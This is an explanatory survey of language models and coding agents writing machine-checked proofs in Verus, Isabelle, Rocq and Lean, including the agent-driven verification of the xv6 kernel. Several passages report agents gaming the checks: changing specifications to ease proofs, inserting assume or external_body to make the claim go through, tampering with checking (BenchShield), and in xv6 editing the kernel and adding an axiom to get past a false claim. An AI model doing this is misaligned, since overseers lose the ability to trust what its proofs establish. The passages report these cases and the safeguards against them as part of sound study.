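Another way to reduce the cost is to train a small model for the task, but there is little training data. The open-source systems verified with Verus total fewer than 200,000 lines. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeruSyn, a pipeline that generates training examples and uses Verus to discard the bad ones.

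Di and colleagues began with a model trained on about 10,000 verified programs and prompted it to write new programs with specifications and proofs. They stopped each round when 95 per cent of the latest programs were near-copies of earlier ones. To cover features the model rarely used, experts wrote close to 1,000 examples based on the Verus tutorial, and the model produced thousands of variations on each. After removing duplicates and repairing some of the failures, the team had 6.9 million verified programs. They added 4,557 records of Sonnet 4.5 working through proofs as an agent, including its reasoning and corrections.

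They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open model, and tested it on 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks from systems they had not used for training. Each model could make up to 600 attempts per task, without a coding agent.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 19% | not reported |
| Qwen trained on the 6.9 million programs only | 20% | not reported |
| Qwen trained on the agent records only | 41% | not reported |
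| Qwen trained on both | 49% | $0.61 |
| o4-mini | 24% | $16.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | $39.24 |

The agent records improved the result far more than the millions of invented programs, which barely helped on their own. The invented programs did help when combined with the records, perhaps because most of them are short and cover Verus's basic features, while the records show how to work through a long proof. On small textbook programs, the invented programs helped more than the records.

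The difference in cost is smaller than it appears in the table, because making hundreds of separate attempts is an expensive way to use Sonnet 4.5. When run as an agent, Sonnet 4.5 solves about 83 per cent of tasks from the same six systems at $5.30 per task, calculated from the results in *VeruSAGE*. The small trained model is still much cheaper, but it solves far fewer tasks, partly because 47 were too long for it and Di and colleagues counted them as failures.

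### Can models fill in the solver's reasoning?

A model working with Verus can leave many steps to the solver. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, tested whether models could supply these steps themselves. The solver can print its proof, but the proof for a function of about 30 lines ran to 10,003 lines, most of them trivial. So they used a language model to translate the solver's proofs into readable Verus assertions, invariants and lemmas, and checked the results with Verus.

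Xie and Wang did this for the 150 programs in the AutoVerus benchmark, which made the proofs 6.5 times as long on average. They then deleted parts of the proofs to create 1,988 completion tasks, called VCoT-Bench. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each answer had the right meaning, and it agreed with the researchers in 92.7 per cent of the cases they checked. An answer received partial credit if only its meaning or only its syntax was right.

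Sonnet 4.5 scored 72 per cent when a tenth of the proof was missing and 17 per cent when all of it was. It did better on loop invariants (69 per cent) than on assertions (40 per cent). It scored about 20 points lower when the gap was in the middle of a proof than at either end. Most of the ten models showed similar patterns, and Xie and Wang conclude that current models depend heavily on the surrounding proof.

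Models can produce valid proofs despite the low scores. In the ExVerus tests, Sonnet 4.5 verified more than 80 per cent of a nearly identical set of programs with a basic retry loop. VCoT-Bench tests the narrower task of matching the meaning of a particular detailed proof, although Silva and colleagues found that successful proofs often use a different argument. The benchmark is more useful for showing which steps are difficult for a model, such as stating precise facts about the program's state partway through a proof. The model has to supply those facts as assertions when the solver cannot find them.

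## Generating proofs in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Verus leaves most small proof steps to a solver. In a proof assistant, a model has to write more of the steps itself, but it also gets more feedback. Each tactic may simplify a goal, split it into several, or close it, and the assistant then displays the proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for proving them.

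### Working backwards with the wp tactic

Proofs about imperative code usually start from the postcondition and work backwards. One pass through the loop in `fill` runs `buf[i] = v` and then `i = i + 1`. Suppose the postcondition is that every byte before position i equals v. Then before `i = i + 1` runs, every byte before position i + 1 must equal v. The assignment `buf[i] = v` sets the byte at i, so before that assignment it is enough that every byte before position i equals v. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the postcondition. The last step is to show that the actual precondition implies it, which is trivial here because the loop invariant is the same condition.

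The seL4 proofs automate this reasoning with a tactic called wp, which applies existing lemmas about smaller operations so that nobody has to expand a kernel operation into individual assignments. In the three-line proof that He and colleagues reproduce, that swapping two capabilities creates no dangling pointers, wp appears in the second line:

```isabelle
apply (wp set_cap_valid_objs
       | simp split del: if_split)+
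```

By this point the goal contains the definition of the swap, which begins with two calls to `set_cap`, the operation that stores a capability in a slot. `set_cap_valid_objs` is an existing lemma about that operation. The `|` lets Isabelle use either wp or the simplifier, simp, and the `+` repeats the choice until neither makes progress. wp produces conditions that simp can reduce, and simp reshapes the goal so that wp can continue. The last few words stop simp from splitting every `if` into separate cases.

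The lemma's statement does not indicate this recipe. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the two models that failed to prove it in He and colleagues' test, both identified it as coming from seL4. The attempt that left seven subgoals unfolded the definition correctly but then used wp only once, without naming `set_cap_valid_objs`. The models still had no proof after several rounds of error messages, and their reasoning was often wrong about what wp does. This is a single lemma, and the models had no access to the project's files, so the result is weak evidence of what a current agent with that access could do.

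Finding the right lemma is hard because there are so many. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) counted about 67,000 theorem-style declarations in 2,016 files of the seL4 proofs. A prompt can include only a few of them, so a program has to choose which ones to include.

Ahn and colleagues built PROMISE, which looks for similar proof states to choose which proof patterns to show the model. They replayed existing proofs and stored 72,749 intermediate goals, each with the commands that completed the proof from that point. For a new goal, PROMISE finds 30 stored goals with a similar structure and keeps the eight whose subject matter is closest. It shows the model up to five of the resulting proof patterns with the lemma names removed, so a pattern might read "simplify, then apply wp with some lemma about preconditions". A separate list gives the names of lemmas that Isabelle can use at that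 point.

### Searching step by step or writing the whole proof

Step-by-step search lets a program abandon a bad step as soon as Isabelle rejects it. The system by He et al. keeps a tree of proof states and picks up to five promising ones in each round. A fine-tuned model proposes 128 next steps for each of these states, and Isabelle runs them all.

The system then uses simple rules to try to repair the rejected steps. If a tactic does not fit the goal, the system tries the same lemmas with common tactics. If a lemma does not exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with the most similar names. These repairs led to proofs for about a quarter of 77 theorems where none of the model's first suggestions worked.

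QuickCheck and Nitpick, two tools that come with Isabelle, look for values that make a goal false. The system drops any branch that contains a false goal, because it can't be proved, and also drops duplicate states. For one lemma about detecting signed overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44 per cent led to duplicate states, and counterexamples ruled out 52 per cent of the rest, leaving about a quarter of the steps. This filtering saved time but did not directly raise the overall success rate.

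The system ranks the remaining states by the model's average confidence in the steps that led to them. If the search fails, the system passes the 16 highest-ranked states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that selects relevant lemmas, sends the goal to external automatic provers and tries to rebuild their answer as an Isabelle proof.

This approach can be slow because it calls Isabelle constantly, and a single step in some of seL4's proofs about C code takes more than a minute. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these calls by having a model write the whole proof at once. Its tool, AutoReal, uses a fine-tuned model that adds a comment after each step explaining how the proof state should change. Isabelle checks only the finished proof. If the proof fails, the model starts again without seeing the error, making up to 256 attempts in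 total.

The training data for AutoReal included about 200,000 of these explanations. The model wrote them before it was fine-tuned, using the real proof states before and after each step. Zhang and colleagues also give AutoReal the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. On a subset of 105 theorems, the original model proved 1 without these definitions and lemmas and 6 with them. After training on the explanations, it proved 24 without them and 57 with them.

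### Comparing the results on seL4

PROMISE searches step by step like He and colleagues' system, but it uses general models without further training. The table compares the three.

| | He and colleagues' system | AutoReal | PROMISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test theorems | About 2,800, partly a random sample and partly from separate areas of the project | All 660 in ten files, one from each category of proof | 223, in three levels |
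| Model | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.1 |
| Search budget | 128 candidate steps per state, then Sledgehammer | Up to 256 whole proofs | About 30 model queries per theorem, up to 12 steps deep |
| Theorems proved | 78% | 52% | 54% with Qwen |
| Results by difficulty | About 20% when the human proof exceeds ten lines | From 28% for proofs about C code to 72% for one set of capability proofs | With Qwen, 77%, 36% and 30% on the three levels |
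| Protection against copying | Some test theorems from areas absent from the training data | Test proofs excluded from the training data | Target theorem excluded from retrieval |

The success rates in the table do not show which system is best, because the studies tested different theorems. All three include results for Selene, an older method that shows a model a few solved examples and asks for a whole proof. Zhang and colleagues cite a success rate of 27 per cent for Selene with GPT-4 on 340 theorems. In He and colleagues' tests, it proved 5.6 per cent with GPT-4o. Ahn and colleagues wrote their own version, gave it GPT-4.1 and five attempts per theorem, and proved 38.5 per cent of the 200 theorems in their first two levels. The models and numbers of attempts also differ, but Selene's success rate with GPT-4o was about a fifth of its rate with the older GPT-4, which suggests that the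 choice of theorems has a large effect.

AutoReal was given the lemmas from the human proof, while the other two systems had to find them. In the test on 105 theorems, providing those lemmas raised the number of proofs from 24 to 57, so AutoReal's score would probably be much lower without them.

Ahn and colleagues do not define their three levels, so it is unclear what kinds of theorem the scores cover. PROMISE proved 51 per cent of the theorems in the first two levels with GPT-4.1, compared with 62.5 per cent with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the detailed prompt restricted the stronger model. This resembles the Verus experiments, in which close guidance helped weak models but held back Sonnet 4.5.

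The 78 per cent success rate that He and colleagues report includes many theorems that need no language model, since Sledgehammer alone proved 40 per cent. The paper's counts of 2,167 proved theorems and 692 unsolved ones give a slightly lower rate of about 76 per cent.

### Proof length and the claim about human effort

He and colleagues' system succeeds steadily less often as the human proof gets longer, and proves about 20 per cent of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. The 341 proofs that AutoReal found are also short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each.

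He and colleagues claim that their system cuts the human effort of writing proofs by 79.8 per cent. The figure comes from a simulation in which the system received the first part of each human proof and tried to finish it. If it needed 30 per cent of the lines, they counted 70 per cent of the effort as saved. Nearly all of the saving comes from the 77.6 per cent of theorems that the system proved with no help, each of which counts as 100 per cent saved, however short its proof. These theorems account for only 36.2 per cent of the lines in the human proofs, which is probably a better guide to the labour involved.

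Giving the system more of the human proof helped surprisingly little. Even with 90 per cent of the lines, it finished only 86 per cent of the proofs. People had also already written the statement of every lemma in the benchmark, and the simulation does not include that work.

He and colleagues also examined the failures. In one part of the test set, they looked at theorems that the system failed to prove. Of 5.4 million rejected steps on these theorems, 61 per cent cited a lemma, method or constant that did not exist in that context, and 18 per cent used a tactic that did not fit the goal. In the other two parts, 96 per cent of failed searches got more than ten steps deep before running out of budget, so the system usually made some progress but could not finish.

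Isabelle found genuine counterexamples to 23 of the 241 unsolved theorems in the first of these groups, so those 23 could not be proved as stated. An assumption had probably gone missing when each theorem was extracted from its original file.

### Whether the models had seen the proofs

The seL4 proofs are public, so they may have been in any of these models' pretraining data, even if the test theorems were excluded from fine-tuning. Some evidence suggests that recall alone does not explain the results. Before fine-tuning, He and colleagues' two models proved almost nothing, even with tree search. Their system's proofs resembled the human ones less as the proofs got longer. For a lemma about memory faults that people had proved with one compound command, it wrote 29 steps and used none of the specialised lemmas in the human proof. With AutoReal, 94 per cent of the proofs differed from the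 originals, although even a small difference counted.

A subtler problem is that excluding the target theorem from retrieval doesn't always exclude its proof, because the project may contain a near-copy. Ahn and colleagues illustrate PROMISE with a lemma stating that a kernel call preserves the kernel's invariants. The best example PROMISE retrieves is a lemma that differs only in the type of the kernel's state and has the same proof. PROMISE hides the lemma names in the example, but it supplies a list of names that includes one of the two the proof needs.

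Copying a twin's proof is reasonable in everyday work, since a human engineer would do the same, but it makes the success rate less informative about a new module without twins. The random part of He and colleagues' sample could have the same problem, because one twin may be in the training data and the other in the test set. The best estimate for new code is their result on areas absent from the training data, where the system proved 70 per cent of the theorems and Sledgehammer alone proved 41 per cent.

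### IsabeLLM and a consensus protocol

A smaller project shows that long proofs are not always hard for language models. *IsabeLLM* (Jones and Knottenbelt, 2026) proves properties of Bitcoin's consensus protocol, the rules by which computers on the network agree on a history of transactions. The proofs are about an abstract model of the protocol, not its code. This model represents competing histories as branches of a tree, and assumes that honest participants control most of the computing power and that every participant sees the same tree. The main theorem states that all the longest branches agree up to a certain depth.

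IsabeLLM has a language model write a whole proof and then repairs it. Sledgehammer tries to fix each line that fails, and the language model receives any remaining errors along with a record of the lines that already work. In an earlier version without this record, the model often undid Sledgehammer's fixes.

The earlier version also wasted attempts on false steps, so the new one uses Nitpick to find counterexamples. In one proof, the language model tried to show that any tree in a list is strictly shorter than the tallest. Nitpick returned a list of one tree, which is the tallest and cannot be shorter than itself. The correct claim is that each tree is at most as tall as the tallest.

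Jones and Knottenbelt tested IsabeLLM on 16 lemmas, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 94.4 per cent of attempts with DeepSeek R1T2 Chimera, the best of the three models tested, compared with 76.3 per cent for the earlier version with DeepSeek R1. AutoReal instead counts a theorem as proved if any one of 256 attempts succeeds. By that standard, IsabeLLM proved all 16 lemmas.

Fourteen of the 16 proofs have at least 15 lines, a length at which He and colleagues' system usually failed. The comparison is rough because IsabeLLM's proof style is more verbose. It probably matters more that everything IsabeLLM needs is in one file and Isabelle's main library, so the model can read all the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas. It also had 22 proofs from a simpler version of the same protocol as examples, and did less well on some of the lemmas that had no counterpart there. Jones and Knottenbelt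 expect the method to have difficulty with projects that have many files, where the context no longer fits in a prompt.

### Coding agents that run the checker themselves

In all these systems, a fixed program decides when to call the model and what to show it. In an older test, from 2025, Qin and colleagues tried models on FSCQ, a file system with a Rocq proof that it stays correct even if the computer crashes. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash reportedly covered only 38 per cent of the proofs.

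A coding agent can instead decide which files to read, when to run the checker and what to do about an error. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes an early trial from 2025. A Galois engineer had Claude Code formalise a 2009 research paper in Lean. The paper presents a logic for concurrent programs in which permissions control what each thread may do.

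The engineer had already tried models built to prove individual Lean theorems and found them of little help. Proving a theorem is only part of the work, which also includes choosing definitions, dividing large theorems into lemmas and working out why something fails. In this project, for example, one theorem about associativity turned out to be false because of the data type chosen earlier. Claude Code had to switch to a different type and rewrite the definitions and proofs that depended on it, which it managed on its second attempt, under close supervision.

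The engineer first asked the agent for a plan, then directed it through the plan one stage at a time. The agent stated each theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, and proved it later by running Lean, reading the errors and trying again. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean, roughly half of them proof, and the engineer had written almost none of them. The agent made noticeably better progress after he installed a tool that let it inspect the proof state and test small pieces of code.

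Even so, he thought the work took much longer than it would have by hand. The agent often got stuck repeating similar fixes, especially after a change to a central definition. The most damaging mistakes were rare conceptual ones that caused no error in Lean. The agent wrote its misunderstandings in comments, later treated those comments as fact, and based more work on them. Lean could confirm that the theorems followed from the definitions, but not that the definitions matched the paper, so an expert would still have to check them. This is one person's experience with one project, and he did not time himself doing the same work by hand.

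Agents have since worked with less supervision. Two examples, both in Rocq, are Fang and Xiong's RISC-V interpreter and Claude's no-crash proofs for fuzz tests. Ahn and colleagues cite a report that a model working under human guidance on CertiCoq, a compiler project, wrote a Rocq proof of about 7,800 lines by adapting an existing proof of a similar compiler step. Another project has given agents a whole teaching kernel, xv6, to verify.

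None of the three seL4 studies tested an agent of this kind, so their success rates may understate what current models can do on seL4. He et al. suggest combining the two approaches, with a large model planning the proof and dividing it into smaller goals, and a small fine-tuned model generating and ranking the many candidate steps. This could help with long proofs, where their system is weakest, while keeping costs down. Running their tree search with a general model through a paid API cost about $4.10 per theorem and proved fewer theorems than running it with their small fine-tuned model.

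## Verifying a whole operating system kernel with agents

Xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel runs programs as separate processes on several processor cores and includes a file system that has to survive power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified the kernel with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to their revision of 11 October 2026, the kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 machine instructions, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days, including building a new verification framework, MachCSL.

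The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. It uses the Sail model of RISC-V, a formal processor description that RISC-V International has adopted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk controller, the serial ports and power failures. In the combined model, eight cores and the devices run at once, and any of them can act between two steps of a single instruction on another core. The proof also covers the boot code, which the original seL4 proof left out.

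xv6 was not designed to be verified. Apart from fixing bugs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little, mostly debugging features that skipped locks so that students could print messages from a broken kernel. Elsewhere, they made the proof fit the existing code. For example, the kernel panics (deliberately halts) if its memory-mapping function finds an address already in use. A malicious program file could try to trigger this panic by requesting so much memory that the mapping would run into a page the kernel keeps at the top of the address range. The proof shows that the panic never happens, because the kernel would run out of physical memory first.

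### The theorem about "echo hello world"

The main theorem describes what can appear on the system's console, a text terminal on a serial port. It covers only the power going on and off, the bytes a user types and the bytes the system prints. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond only with `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, such as `exec echo failed` when memory runs out.

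The theorem also covers `cat`, `grep` and a few other commands, including pipes and output to files. If a user runs `echo again > f` and then turns the machine off and on, any result that `cat f | grep a` prints must be `again`. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the theorem allows any console output from then on but still guarantees the kernel's invariants. A similar provision covers unverified programs in a sandbox.

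A lot of code has to work for those two words to appear. The kernel starts a program called init, which starts the shell. The shell reads the typed line and creates a new process, which loads `echo` from the disk. Meanwhile, an interrupt can arrive, the scheduler can move a process to another core, or the disk controller can write to memory. The theorem covers every order in which these things can happen, so it would be false if a bug could change the output in any of them. Proving the theorem required proofs about init, the shell and the commands as well as the kernel.

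The theorem only limits what the system may print, so a kernel that hung at startup would satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator shows that it does print the expected words, although nothing proves that it always will. The theorem also doesn't rule out data leaking from one process to another.

### Proving concurrent code one function at a time

With eight cores and several devices, a proof can't go through every order of events separately. MachCSL avoids this by using concurrent separation logic, in which code needs ownership of a piece of memory before it may change it. It builds on Iris, an existing framework for such proofs in Rocq. Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain the idea with a shared counter:

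```c
void f(void) {
  acquire(&lk);
  count++;
  release(&lk);
}
```

The processor may need three instructions for `count++`: load the value, add one, and store the result. If two cores ran them at once when `count` was 5, both could load 5 and store 6, losing one increment. The lock `lk` prevents this. In the proof, the lock owns `count` while the lock is free. A function that acquires the lock receives ownership of `count` and must give it back to release the lock. Until then, no other code has permission to access `count`, so the proof can treat the three instructions as though the machine had only one core.

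If code takes the wrong lock, its proof cannot be completed. One bug in the xv6 kernel was that, when a process ended, the cleanup function changed the record of that process's parent while holding the process's own lock. A different lock protects that record, so the proof had no ownership of it and could not justify the write.

Contracts take an unusual form in MachCSL because function returns do not exist at the processor level. The processor keeps fetching instructions, and an interrupt can redirect it at any time. The contract of `acquire` therefore states that the processor can safely run forever from the function's first instruction. To use this contract, the caller must prove that the processor can safely run forever from the return address, assuming the caller then owns whatever the lock protects.

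### Why most specifications went unaudited

Agents wrote the 85,030 lines of specifications for the kernel's functions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could check most of these specifications less carefully because they don't appear in the final theorem. Each function's proof assumes that the functions it calls meet their specifications, and a separate file then replaces those assumptions with proofs. This continues up through the callers to the first instruction the processor runs at power-on, so the final theorem is a statement about the machine and its console.

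Rocq rejects the final proof if the contracts don't fit together. For instance, an impossible precondition makes a function's own proof trivial, but no caller can meet it, so the caller's proof fails. The caller's proof also fails if the postcondition it relies on is too weak.

Trying to combine two proofs exposed a bug in xv6's serial port code. Xv6 wrote to the port in two ways, one for the kernel's debugging messages and one for output from user programs. Each checked that the port's queue had room and then added its bytes. Agents proved each one correct separately, but the proofs could not be combined because each relied on a contract that gave its code control of the port. The conflict reflected a real bug, since both pieces of code could find the same last free place in the queue and write to it. Making them share one lock fixed the bug.

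People still have to read the final statement. It depends on 4,627 lines of definitions in addition to the Sail model. Of these, 1,591 lines describe the permitted output, and nearly all the rest describe shared memory and the devices. Together, the definitions are about as long as seL4's abstract specification.

Proving the final theorem also can't expose a bad specification for behaviour that the theorem doesn't depend on. For example, the system call `kill` ends the process with a given number. If a program called it with the number 0, xv6 marked an unused slot in its process table as killed, and the next process to take that slot died as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug because it made the specification of `kill` look odd. An agent could have written a contract that specified this behaviour as correct, and the theorem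 about `echo` would probably still have held.

### Comparing the proof's size with seL4's

The xv6 development has about 240 lines of Rocq for each line of kernel source. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines of Isabelle per line of C. But the xv6 total includes a lot besides the proof of the kernel:

| Part of the xv6 development | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|
| Generated files, such as the processor model and the kernel's bytes | 331,166 |
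| General theory of the logic, the instructions and the devices | 265,349 |
| Specifications and proofs for the kernel | 724,667 |
| User programs and the console theorem | 263,801 |
| Tests and other files | 12,457 |

The kernel's own share comes to about 109 lines per line of source. This figure still isn't directly comparable with seL4's, because the two proofs cover different things. The original seL4 proof stopped at the C code. The verified seL4 kernel uses one core, handles interrupts only at a few points, leaves out devices that write directly to memory, and has no file system inside the kernel. However, the seL4 team's isolation proof shows that programs can't read each other's data, which the xv6 theorem doesn't show.

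The way agents write proofs also affects their length. People prefer short proofs, so they use tactics that search for the steps. In the xv6 development, agents often replaced these tactics with the exact steps, which take more lines but are faster for Rocq to check. An agent later translated the whole development into Lean, and the Lean version proves the same results in about half as many lines.

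The xv6 proof is not especially long for a proof about machine code. Claude's no-crash proofs for fuzz tests, each covering a single entry point, average nearly half its length.

### What agents did well and what people supplied

Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear contract. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. A typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof".

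Much of this work was tedious detail that people would find hard to tolerate. For example, one function finds the position of an entry in the process table by dividing a distance in memory by 360, the size of an entry. The compiler avoids a division instruction by using the fact that 360 = 8 × 45. The compiled code first shifts the distance right by three places, which divides it by 8. It then multiplies the result by a constant M, chosen so that 45 × M leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2^64. If the distance is 360k, the shift gives 45k. Multiplying by M gives k × 45M, and a 64-bit register keeps only the remainder, which is k. The proof is about the compiled code, so it has to show that this trick is valid.

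Agents were much worse at choosing abstractions. Their first specifications for the file system described the contents of individual disk blocks, which made them very long and easy to break. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the agent define inodes (the kernel's records of files), directories and a file-system tree, and write the specifications in those terms. The agent could then finish proofs that had been too complex for it. Concurrency caused similar difficulty. People had to work out which lock or function should own each piece of shared data before agents could do the proofs.

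As in the Verus studies, people had to divide the problem before models could do the proofs, so the result depended on expert direction. Kaashoek co-created xv6, and both researchers had worked on FSCQ, the verified file system that Qin and colleagues later used to test models. A team new to verification might not get the same result with the same agents.

The project at first kept each function's specification, proof and related abstractions in one file, and agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then gave each function four files: one for the specification, one for facts about its instructions, one for the proof, and one that connects the function to those it calls. This made it clearer to agents what to edit and let several work in parallel without conflicts.

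For large changes, a highly capable model such as Claude Fable planned the work and gave smaller tasks to Opus and Sonnet models. The weaker models could prove individual functions adequately when they didn't have to design the overall proof.

### When agents kept adding lemmas

Several times, an agent working on a large change kept adding lemmas, specifications and case distinctions without getting any closer to the goal, and never finished. In one case, the agent had to prove that the kernel stays safe whatever a user program does, and it began stating theorems about every instruction the program might run and everything its memory might contain. In another, the agent started adding the individual bits of page-table entries to every specification in the project.

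The proof checker can't detect this problem, because each new lemma may be true and have a valid proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich blame their own instructions, since they had not fully understood the problems they set. After watching an agent struggle for several days, they understood the problem better, then stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of these tasks took three attempts.

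One task was to prove that the file system stays consistent after a crash. Xv6 first writes a group of changes to a log on the disk, so that after a power failure it can either complete the whole group or ignore it. The agent's early specifications required a proof for each system call that the file system would be consistent if the power failed and recovery then replayed the log over the call's changes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the agent prove once, for the log itself, that a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all. Proofs about the rest of the file system could then treat the disk as moving directly from the old state to the new one.

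Agents also made assumptions that were hard to see and correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent write a status report, then gave it to a new agent with no memory of the earlier work and asked it to explain the problem and its plan. This often exposed a bad assumption. The engineer in the Galois trial had met the same problem. A fresh start did not remove the influence of old designs already in the project's files, and revising a specification took much more supervision than writing a new one.

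Sometimes it helped to have agents review each other's work. One agent was adapting the proof of the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory, to a more realistic memory model in which a core may briefly read old values. It spent about two days finding flaws in its own design and revising it. Asking it to reconsider did not help.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich then gave the design documents to a second agent, which quickly found several deep problems. A third agent found more. The design and a Rocq outline, which contained the definitions and statements but assumed the proofs, went back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The agent working on the proofs then completed them in about two hours. This was one project, not a controlled comparison, and the reviewing agents had the advantage of starting fresh.

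Failed proofs could be useful too. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure about a specification, they asked an agent to prove it anyway, expecting it to fail. The attempt took little effort, and the cases the agent couldn't prove showed them what to change. This worked less well late in the project, when a change to one specification could affect many files. While they were proving the theorem about `echo`, each round of changes took about an hour and often revealed only one more problem.

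### The bugs in xv6

The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in the `grep` command, and two in the hardware model and its tools. When `grep` reached a line of 1,023 bytes or more, it stopped reading as though the file had ended and gave no error.

Some of the kernel bugs could cause a panic. Each inode stores a count of its file's names, and xv6 did not check this count for overflow. A user could create so many names for one file that the count wrapped around to a negative value, and deleting one of the names then crashed the kernel. The kernel could also panic if a process tried to open `..` after someone had deleted both its current directory and that directory's parent.

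A third bug affected writes that failed halfway. If the data spanned two pages of memory and the second page was missing, the kernel copied the first part into its cached copy of the disk block, then returned an error without adding the block to the log. Programs that read the file saw the new data until the kernel reused that space in the cache, and then saw the old data again. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found this bug while proving that every changed block reaches the log.

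The subtlest bug was a race in `iput`, the function that releases a reference to an inode. While an inode is in use, the kernel keeps a copy of it in memory and counts the references to it. When a file has no names left and is no longer in use, `iput` marks its inode on disk as free.

The old code did this in the wrong order. It marked the inode as free and released the inode's lock, and only then took a second lock to reduce the reference count. For a moment it held neither lock. Suppose process A is giving up the last reference to a deleted file, whose inode has the number 7, while process B creates a file:

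| Step | What happens | References in memory | Inode 7 on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marks the inode as free and releases its lock | 1 | Free |
| 2 | B creates a file, and the kernel reuses inode 7 for it | 2 | In use, one name |
| 3 | B deletes the file and gives up its reference, but `iput` sees a count of 2 and does not free the inode | 1 | In use, no names |
| 4 | A takes the second lock and reduces the count | 0 | In use, no names |

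At the end, nobody is using the inode and no name leads to it, but the disk still lists it as in use. The kernel can't reuse it until the next restart, when a scan finds and frees such inodes. In the corrected version, `iput` reduces the reference count before marking the inode as free, so B can't receive inode 7 while A still has a reference to it.

The bug first showed up in the proof of a different function, `ialloc`, which finds a free inode for a new file. That proof had to show that no other process could change the inode while `ialloc` was setting it up, which was false because of the race. The agent did not recognise the bug. It tried changing the kernel's code in one attempt and adding an axiom in another, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught both. They were unsure about their own fix, because it worked differently from the rest of the file system, and they added it to the official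 version of xv6 only after the proof succeeded.

### What whole projects have cost

The xv6 project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the rental of several cloud computers. Agents ran for 2,153 hours, including time waiting for Rocq, and produced 235 million output tokens. These counts are slightly low because about 9 per cent of the session records are missing. Subscriptions have a flat price, so paying per token might have cost much more.

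The $3,000 does not include the researchers' time, which was probably the largest cost. The two researchers wrote 160,000 words of prompts. If both worked full time for all 102 days, they spent about seven person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for the seL4 proof and its supporting tools. The proofs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the reduction in labour is very large.

The reported proof of Signal's messaging protocol, in half a day for less than $500, suggests an even greater saving. That saving is harder to judge because Inc. Russia does not explain which properties the tool proved, or whether the proof covers the app's code or only a model of the protocol. A model can be much easier to verify, since it may leave out memory management and hardware. Chuyue Sun, who led the work, joined &Truth in August. The company has raised $70 million and aims to automate verification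 for any programming language.

Agents can also write the program they verify. *Vero* (2026) examines whether they can build whole software repositories this way, producing both the code and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. An agent that writes its own code can choose code that is easy to prove correct, as Fang and Xiong's agent could when it wrote its RISC-V interpreter. The agents working on xv6 instead had to verify an existing kernel.

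## Checking that the proof establishes what it claims

A tool can print "verified" for an agent's proof even though the code does not do what people wanted, because the tool confirms only that the proof supports the claims it is given. If `fill` contains any of the lines below, Frama-C can accept a proof that does not show that the program that runs sets all n bytes to v.

| Problem | A line that causes it | Why the proof succeeds |
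|---|---|---|
| Unproved assumption | `//@ admit \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> buf[k] == v;` after the loop | The tool takes the postcondition for granted |
| Precondition that no caller can meet | `requires n < 0;` | n is unsigned, so the precondition is contradictory and implies anything |
| Weakened postcondition | `ensures buf[0] == v;` | The contract now covers only one byte |
| Changed code | `while (i < n)`, when the program in use has `while (i < n - 1)` | The proof is about a corrected copy |
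| Vacuous theorem | `ensures \forall integer k; n <= k < n ==> buf[k] == v;` | No k is both at least n and less than n, so the postcondition covers no bytes |

Models sometimes get a proof accepted by assuming the claim they were asked to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* includes a Verus example in which a model had to verify a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit. The model copied the claim into an `assume` statement, which Verus accepts without proof. Similarly, marking a function `external_body` makes Verus trust the function's contract without checking its body.

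The shortcut can also be several steps away from the theorem. In a case study on linked lists in Rust, *Fewer Assumptions by Design* describes weak specifications that went unnoticed because the proofs used lemmas about unverified functions. Verus still reported these proofs as verified.

Researchers try to prevent agents from cheating by using both instructions and tools. The prompt in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) forbids agents from using `assume` or `admit` and from changing contracts or code, and the agents can run a program that reports cheating. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes another form of cheating, in which agents gained credit by tampering with the checking itself.

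### An extra axiom and a fresh disk in xv6

Two of these problems came up in the xv6 project. The first arose when a race in `iput` made a claim in the proof of `ialloc` false. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that the agent did not spot the bug and instead changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past the claim.

Either change could have led to an accepted proof, but the edited code would have made it a proof about a different kernel, and the axiom would have made it depend on an unproved claim. If such a claim contradicts something provable, every statement becomes provable, so a bad axiom can also invalidate proofs that have nothing to do with `ialloc`.

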